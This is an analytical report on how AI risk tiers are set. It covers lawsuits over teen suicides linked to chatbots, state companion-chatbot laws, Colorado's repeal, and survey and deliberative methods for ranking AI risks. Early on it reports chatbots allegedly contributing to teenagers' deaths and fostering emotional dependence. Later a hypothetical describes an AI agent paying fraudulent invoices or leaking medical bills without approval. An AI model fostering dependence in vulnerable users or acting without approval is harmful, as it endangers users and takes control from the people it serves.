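In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had also died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The lawsuits allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. This is hard to prove in any single case, but the lawsuits gave legislators a specific harm and product to address.

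New York and California were the first to act on AI companions. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, signed in October 2025, added protections for minors, such as reminders to take breaks and measures against sexual content, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. The day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

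Colorado followed in 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators must estimate users' ages and protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. They must also have a procedure for users at risk of suicide, and may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. These duties go well beyond the disclosure the AI Act requires of most chatbots. The EU's 2026 amendments did not create a stricter tier for companion chatbots.

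California legislators introduced their bill in January 2025, a few months after the Florida mother sued and well before the Californian parents did. The first lawsuit may therefore have prompted the bill, but the second could only have helped it pass.

Polls are less useful for dating the change. *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026), in the conservative Christian outlet The Washington Stand, reports a survey of 6,200 American voters by the Institute for Family Studies. Seventy-one per cent had a negative view of how AI will affect society, and a substantial majority thought AI companies should be regulated and liable for harm. Harmful chatbots were among the reasons they gave. The article appeared in January 2026, after California and New York had acted, so it can't show that opinion came first.

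Colorado offers the most useful comparison, because the same legislature passed its chatbot law and repealed the high-risk category in the same month, with the same public, governor and technology industry. One difference is that people could easily picture the victims of a harmful chatbot, while an applicant wrongly rejected by software may never find out. The chatbot law also burdens fewer companies than a law covering every employer and lender that uses such software. And the federal government was less hostile to it, since the executive order calling on Congress to override state AI laws exempted those on child safety.

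### Majorities without a federal law

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but in December 2026 the United States still had no federal law that sorts AI uses by risk.

The executive branch has focused much of its effort on limiting state regulation of AI. The December 2025 order that criticised Colorado also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even Colorado's narrower law did not satisfy the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

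Congress has been less willing to stop the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Public opinion may have contributed, though many governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected. Opinion may do more to block unpopular loosening of the rules than to bring about popular restrictions.

The main federal exception again concerns intimate images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, including AI fakes, without consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Act covers published images, while the EU's ban also covers the tools used to make them.

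States have continued to legislate. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has required employers since October to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved. This is a small step towards addressing the worry about jobs, though the public learns of a loss only after it has happened.

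One reason for federal inaction may be that most voters care more about other issues. Senators also can't tell from a general wish for "more regulation" which bill to vote for. A ban on undressing apps is much easier to support or oppose.

### What came first in each case

| Change | What came first | Who pressed for it | Fit with public opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU ban on intimate fakes | Scandal, where support for a ban may already have been high | 57 members of Parliament, the Greens, France and Spain | Close, though the ban is narrower |
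| EU delay of high-risk duties | Missed deadlines for standards | Commission and industry | Poor |
| Colorado's narrower law | Objections from companies | Industry and the governor, then the federal government | Poor |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Deaths of teenagers | Bereaved parents and child-safety groups | Probably close |
| No federal risk tiers | No single event | The Trump administration opposed state rules | Poor |

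No poll clearly started the process in any of these cases, and none of the changes followed a new estimate of how much harm different systems cause. Restrictions passed when they dealt with one kind of product and an obvious victim, and lawmakers could add them without rewriting the general scheme, as they had with saccharin. The broad high-risk duties had fewer visible supporters when companies complained about the cost.

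This pattern would worry people who want public perception to set the tiers. If opinion counts only after a scandal, the law will respond to visible harms and neglect less visible ones, such as a welfare program rejecting valid claims. It should also worry those who want tiers to follow assessed harm, because the delays in Europe and the repeal in Colorado were no more based on measurement than the bans were.

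### How to test whether opinion was the cause

Five cases can't separate the effect of public opinion from that of scandal, because a scandal can change the minds of both the public and legislators. Researchers could compare American states to see whether those with the most worried residents passed the strictest laws, but opinion may vary too little between states. If support for a chatbot law ranges from 76 to 84 per cent across the states, a poll of 400 people in each would have a standard error of about 2 points, enough to hide many of the differences. Reducing the error to half a point would take 6,400 people per state, or 320,000 in all.

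Comparing several uses of AI would give more variation, since people feel much more strongly about some than about others. Researchers would need to track opinion on each use, as well as lobbying, lawsuits and the progress of any technical standards.

The timing of scandals could also help show whether public opinion has its own influence on risk tiers. The EU had opened the AI Act to amendment for reasons unrelated to Grok, so it was largely luck that a bill was available when the images appeared. Suppose researchers found 40 similar scandals, half of which happened while a suitable bill was open. If 12 of those 20 led to a stricter rule, compared with four of the other 20, an open bill would appear to matter a great deal. The researchers could then check whether restrictions that were popular before the scandal passed more often than other restrictions in the 20 cases with an open bill.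 If they didn't, opinion probably had little influence of its own.

Repeated polls would also show how a scandal leads legislators to act. If 80 per cent of people wanted a ban before and after the scandal, and legislators acted only afterwards, the scandal can't have worked by changing public opinion. It may have made the issue matter more to voters, or it may have shocked the legislators themselves. To tell these apart, pollsters would need to ask how much people care about the issue as well as which side they are on. Researchers would also need to interview legislators soon after the vote, before they start to remember their motives as better than they were.

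## Whether other ways of asking give a usable public ranking

The flat ratings in the four-country survey could mean that people can't tell AI systems apart, or that the questionnaire gave them little chance to. Regulators have good reason to leave the ranking to assessors if people can't tell the systems apart, but if the questionnaire was the problem, another method might produce a ranking that lawmakers could use.

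### What a rating scale hides

Surveys often show risks one at a time, so respondents don't have to compare them with each other. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, experts and US voters used sliders to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, each shown on its own page.

Rating scales can also hide small differences. Suppose a respondent would rate a welfare program 4.4 and an exam grader 4.1 if she could use decimals. On a seven-point scale she gives both a 4, but if a researcher asks which is riskier, she picks the welfare program. People who aren't sure often choose the middle of the scale, which pulls the averages closer together.

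Side-by-side comparison shows which system people think is riskier, but not by how much. If 80 per cent of people call the welfare program riskier than the grader, they could all see a gap of 0.3 points or of four. The four-country survey's main finding was about the spacing between ratings, so a side-by-side survey could rank the same 48 systems clearly without showing that the flat ratings were wrong.

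Asking people to compare systems would still be worthwhile, and it would take little extra effort. Forty-eight systems make 1,128 pairs, far too many for one person to judge. But someone who sees four systems and picks the most and least risky ranks five of the six pairs among them. Participants in the four-country survey already saw four systems each, so two extra clicks per person could have added about 7,000 comparisons to the 1,413 responses.

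Even a clear ranking may not be a ranking of risk as the AI Act defines it. Friedman (2014) had 3,000 Americans make paired comparisons and argues that their priorities reflect values more than factual mistakes. Few people who put counterterrorism ahead of road safety think terrorists kill more Americans than drivers do. They may think some victims deserve more protection, or that government should intervene in some areas of life but not others.

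### Nine choices in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly combine features of a proposal and estimate from people's choices how much each feature matters.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A short text beforehand described the benefits and risks in each area. The proposals aimed to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

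Proposals aimed at safety won roughly 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. Where the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 61 per cent of the time, since 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 61 is about 56. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

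The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Well-paid, highly educated professionals favoured safety less strongly than people with none of those advantages. A government that consults mainly people like its own officials may therefore get a different answer from the one a representative sample would give.

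The ratings put the two aims in the same order as the choices did, so rating scales don't always hide a difference. But people rated two proposals side by side here, unlike participants in the four-country survey. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint, so the ratings alone would have suggested that people wanted every kind of rule. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they use such scales differently, and a forced choice removes that problem.

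But forced choice introduces order bias. People chose the first proposal 55.8 per cent of the time, a bias about as large as the overall effect of safety. Random ordering cancels out this bias in the study, but it would remain in a poll that asks one question in a fixed order.

The experiment doesn't rank AI uses. People preferred safety about equally in all three areas, but nobody asked them which area needed the strictest rules or told them how much a safety rule would reduce innovation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, reports that American voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. That is also a preference between kinds of rule, and it doesn't show legislators which systems should have to meet the standards.

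### Putting a price on the answer

People often support two rules when a pollster asks about each separately. In a University of Maryland survey, 80 per cent of Americans favoured banning deepfakes in political advertisements, and the same share favoured labelling all publicly shared deepfakes. Someone can consistently want both, but the figures don't show whether people would still want the ban if the labels worked.

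Information about costs can greatly change people's answers. Colorado Politics (2026) describes a deliberation on a proposal for the US government to fund a savings bond for every newborn child. Support among Democrats fell from 62 to 21 per cent, and participants decided that the country couldn't afford it. They had also heard other arguments and talked to one another, so the cost may not explain the whole fall. A poll taken only at the start would have greatly overstated Democrats' support for the bond after they had considered its cost.

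Some surveys brief people before asking for their views. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about possible benefits of AI, such as detecting tumours earlier, and about common concerns. A briefing helps people who have heard little about AI (31 per cent of that sample), but it doesn't require respondents to make trade-offs.

Researchers can get a usable public ranking by asking people to trade one harm against another. They might ask people to choose between preventing 100 road deaths and preventing some number of deaths from another cause, then vary that number until the choice becomes difficult. When road deaths were the common comparison, a representative sample of Americans valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster, and about as highly as preventing one on the road. Regulators can use these exchange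 rates as weights, which ratings and simple rankings don't provide.

### Ten dangers in six hours

Deliberative ranking takes longer and gives people more help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it after earlier rankings, such as the EPA's, had described risks too inconsistently to compare easily. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) set out the procedure in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* and tried it on the dangers facing pupils at a fictional school. A 2012 trial on American homeland security shows how it works with members of the public.

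1. The organisers define the risks. They chose ten, including earthquakes, pandemic influenza, oil spills and terrorist nuclear explosions, because people struggle to keep many more in mind.
2. They write a four-page sheet on each risk in the same format. Every sheet covered the same 17 qualities, such as deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst single event, and how far people can control their own exposure.
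3. Each participant ranks the risks alone. Participants also rank the qualities by importance, and the organisers calculate the order of risks that those priorities imply.
4. Participants compare the two rankings and revise their own.
5. They discuss the risks in a group and agree on a joint ranking.
6. Each participant ranks the risks once more in private and can reject the group's view.

The calculation in the third step is the main difference between this method and an ordinary discussion group. Suppose a participant ranks three AI systems and puts a companion chatbot first. She also says she cares most about how hard a system is to avoid, then how many people it harms, then how bad its worst single failure could be. In this simple version, those qualities get weights of three, two and one. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented.

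| System | Hard to avoid (× 3) | People harmed each year (× 2) | Worst failure (× 1) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare program | 9 | 4 | 9 | 44 |
| Exam grader | 8 | 5 | 3 | 37 |
| Companion chatbot | 2 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

The chatbot comes last under her own priorities. She may decide that her first ranking was a reaction to recent news. Or she may realise that she was thinking of teenagers who come to depend on the chatbot, which none of the three columns covers. In that case the organisers learn that their sheets left something out.

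### How far people end up agreeing

Agreement usually rises during the procedure. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of participants.

| Participants | Risks | First ranking | Final ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American risk managers | Invented school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Residents of a Chinese city | Environmental hazards | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Group in Pittsburgh | Homeland security | 0.29 | 0.77 |
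| First group in Santa Monica | Homeland security | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Second group in Santa Monica | Homeland security | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The increase in the first Santa Monica group could be due to chance. But the other groups suggest that people disagreed at first partly because they knew little about the risks. A one-off survey records only their first rankings.

Social pressure could also raise agreement. In the homeland security trial, people's final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first ranking. Participants said the sessions encouraged different views and they had learned from the sheets and the discussion, but people don't always notice when a group has swayed them.

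*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers. The rankings they gave directly were reasonably consistent with those calculated from their priorities, and different groups produced similar rankings. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) extended the test to five groups in China because earlier research had found large cultural differences in how people make decisions.

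The method works least well for rare disasters. One homeland security group ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first, and another ranked it sixth. Participants disagreed about whether it was likely to happen, and the estimates on the sheets ranged too widely to settle the question. Morgan and colleagues also found less consistency and less agreement on a set of risks with highly variable outcomes. Loss of control over AI would probably produce similar disagreement, so a deliberative ranking that covered it should show how far the groups differed as well as the average.

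*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the deliberative homeland security ranking with a nationally representative survey and found the ranking better informed, with less evidence of bias. This is the most direct evidence that the way of asking matters. However, the ranking's participants had answered online advertisements, so they may have differed from the national sample before they read anything. They had also received estimates of the deaths each danger causes, and their final ranking followed those estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.83. This shows that lay people can use good data, but nobody can yet provide such estimates for most AI systems.

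### Deliberations about AI

Deliberative polls are larger. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefings, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. They also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), on a forum about generative AI with nearly 900 people in five countries, explains that if opinions change among participants but not in the control group, the deliberation probably caused the change.

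One such poll dealt directly with AI risk tiers. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The discussions covered AI in work, health care and housing, and the responsibilities of developers and the companies that use their systems. The control groups had 273 and 67 people.

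The Colorado sample was too small for fine distinctions. If half of each group supported a rule, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 9 points, so their final answers would have to differ by about 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's answers before and after helps, but 52 people are still too few to show much about how several systems should rank.

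Seven months later Colorado repealed the law. The senator who had sponsored it also introduced its replacement (Rice 2026, *SB 189*). The state's technology association and chamber of commerce supported the replacement, according to Chambers. No one involved in that process was required to consider what the 254 participants had concluded.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to those if the agent protected privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. Stanford's announcement and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describe these views without giving percentages from before and after deliberation, so a legislator who read only these summaries couldn't tell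 how much deliberation had changed participants' views.

The finding is still useful because it helps clarify what people want when they give a low rating. A low score for "AI agents in finance" could mean that people want no such agents or that they want a confirmation button. These participants mostly seem to have wanted the button or something like it. Meta and five other companies took part in the forum and presented the results as guidance for their products, so any effect on the law would be indirect.

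Starting in May 2026, California invited every resident to contribute views on AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. The state says the recommendations will help guide policy. Because participants chose to take part, Californians in general might rank the themes differently.

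### Four objections and some replies

Deliberation costs more than a poll. The 26 people in the homeland security trial received $100 each, or $2,600 in all, but the researchers also reviewed more than 400 technical reports to write the ten sets of sheets. Other groups can spread that cost by reusing the sheets. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that online tools could make wider participation affordable, though it notes that the evidence for moderated discussion reducing polarisation comes from face-to-face meetings.

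Replacing the participants with software would be cheaper still, but it doesn't work yet. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI agents, built from real people's survey records, with a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0 per cent at the start to 59.2 per cent at the end. Support in the simulated panels started between 29 and 89 per cent, depending on the model, and ended below 50 per cent in every one, so they all produced the wrong majority.

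Whoever organises a deliberation can steer it by choosing the risks, the experts and the wording. This is more worrying when companies pay for the deliberation. Malkin and Alnemr, in *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, examine deliberations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for the forum on AI agents. Such reviewers should catch false or one-sided statements, but it is harder for them to notice a missing question, such as whether companies should sell financial agents at all. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. A regulator could also have a consumer group and a trade association each write a set of briefing sheets, then assign the sets to different groups of participants at random. Comparing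 the groups' rankings would show how much the framing mattered.

A group of eight people can notice a harm that officials missed, but it is too small to show how many citizens would accept a given trade-off. Running the procedure with 20 groups would help, and so would putting the groups' arguments to a large random sample.

The participants have no mandate from voters, and the millions who weren't there haven't changed their minds. In South Korea, the government had agreed in advance to follow the panel, and construction resumed. A legislature could promise only to answer each recommendation publicly within a fixed time, and still make the decision itself. For international rules, a report listed by the Social Science Research Council proposes linking public participation to the UN's new dialogue on AI and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. An independent assembly like the one Landemore proposes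 would be harder to steer, but governments could also ignore it more easily unless they agreed to respond.

### What public input could decide about a bill-paying agent

Policymakers can use public input to find categories missing from the law, to weigh different kinds of harm against one another, or to help set the threshold at which a system moves into a stricter tier. Much of the argument over public opinion and AI tiers treats these uses as one, but methods of asking the public differ in which of them they can support.

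| Method | Reveal a missing category | Weigh kinds of harm | Set a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings one at a time | Only with an open question | Weakly | No |
| Side-by-side choice or forced ranking | No, the list is fixed | Order only | No |
| Trade-offs with stated costs | No | Yes | Yes, if the effects of a rule are known |
| Deliberative ranking | Sometimes | Yes | No, it has no cut-off |
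| Deliberative poll | Yes | Partly | Yes, if people vote on options with stated costs |
| Open consultation | Yes | No | No |

The AI Act has no tier for AI agents that act without approval, and paying a household's bills isn't on its high-risk list. The forum on AI agents suggests that people care about approval across several kinds of task, so lawmakers might consider a category based on approval. This use of public input doesn't need a representative sample, because one participant with a good reason is enough to put a category on the agenda. Lawmakers would then have to find out whether unapproved actions do much harm.

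The agent might, for example, pay a fraudulent €300 invoice or send a medical bill to a stranger. Accountants can't say how many false payments are as bad as one leaked medical bill, but a large sample of the public can, through paired trade-offs. If people find it hard to choose between one leak and three false payments, the leak gets three times the weight of a false payment. A deliberative ranking would help if many respondents had never thought about such leaks.

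Suppose the agent makes ten false payments in every 10,000, and a rule requiring the user's approval would cut this to two. If each approval takes 20 seconds, users would spend about 56 hours approving 10,000 payments to prevent eight errors, or about seven hours per error. A survey could find the public's threshold by giving random groups different figures for the hours spent per error prevented and seeing where support for the rule falls below half. If that happens at ten hours, the rule passes because it takes only seven.

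But suppose that in a trial, people approve most payments without reading them, so errors fall only from ten to eight. The rule then takes about 28 hours for each error it prevents, and it fails the same public threshold. The public's values haven't changed, and no survey could have revealed how carelessly people would approve payments.
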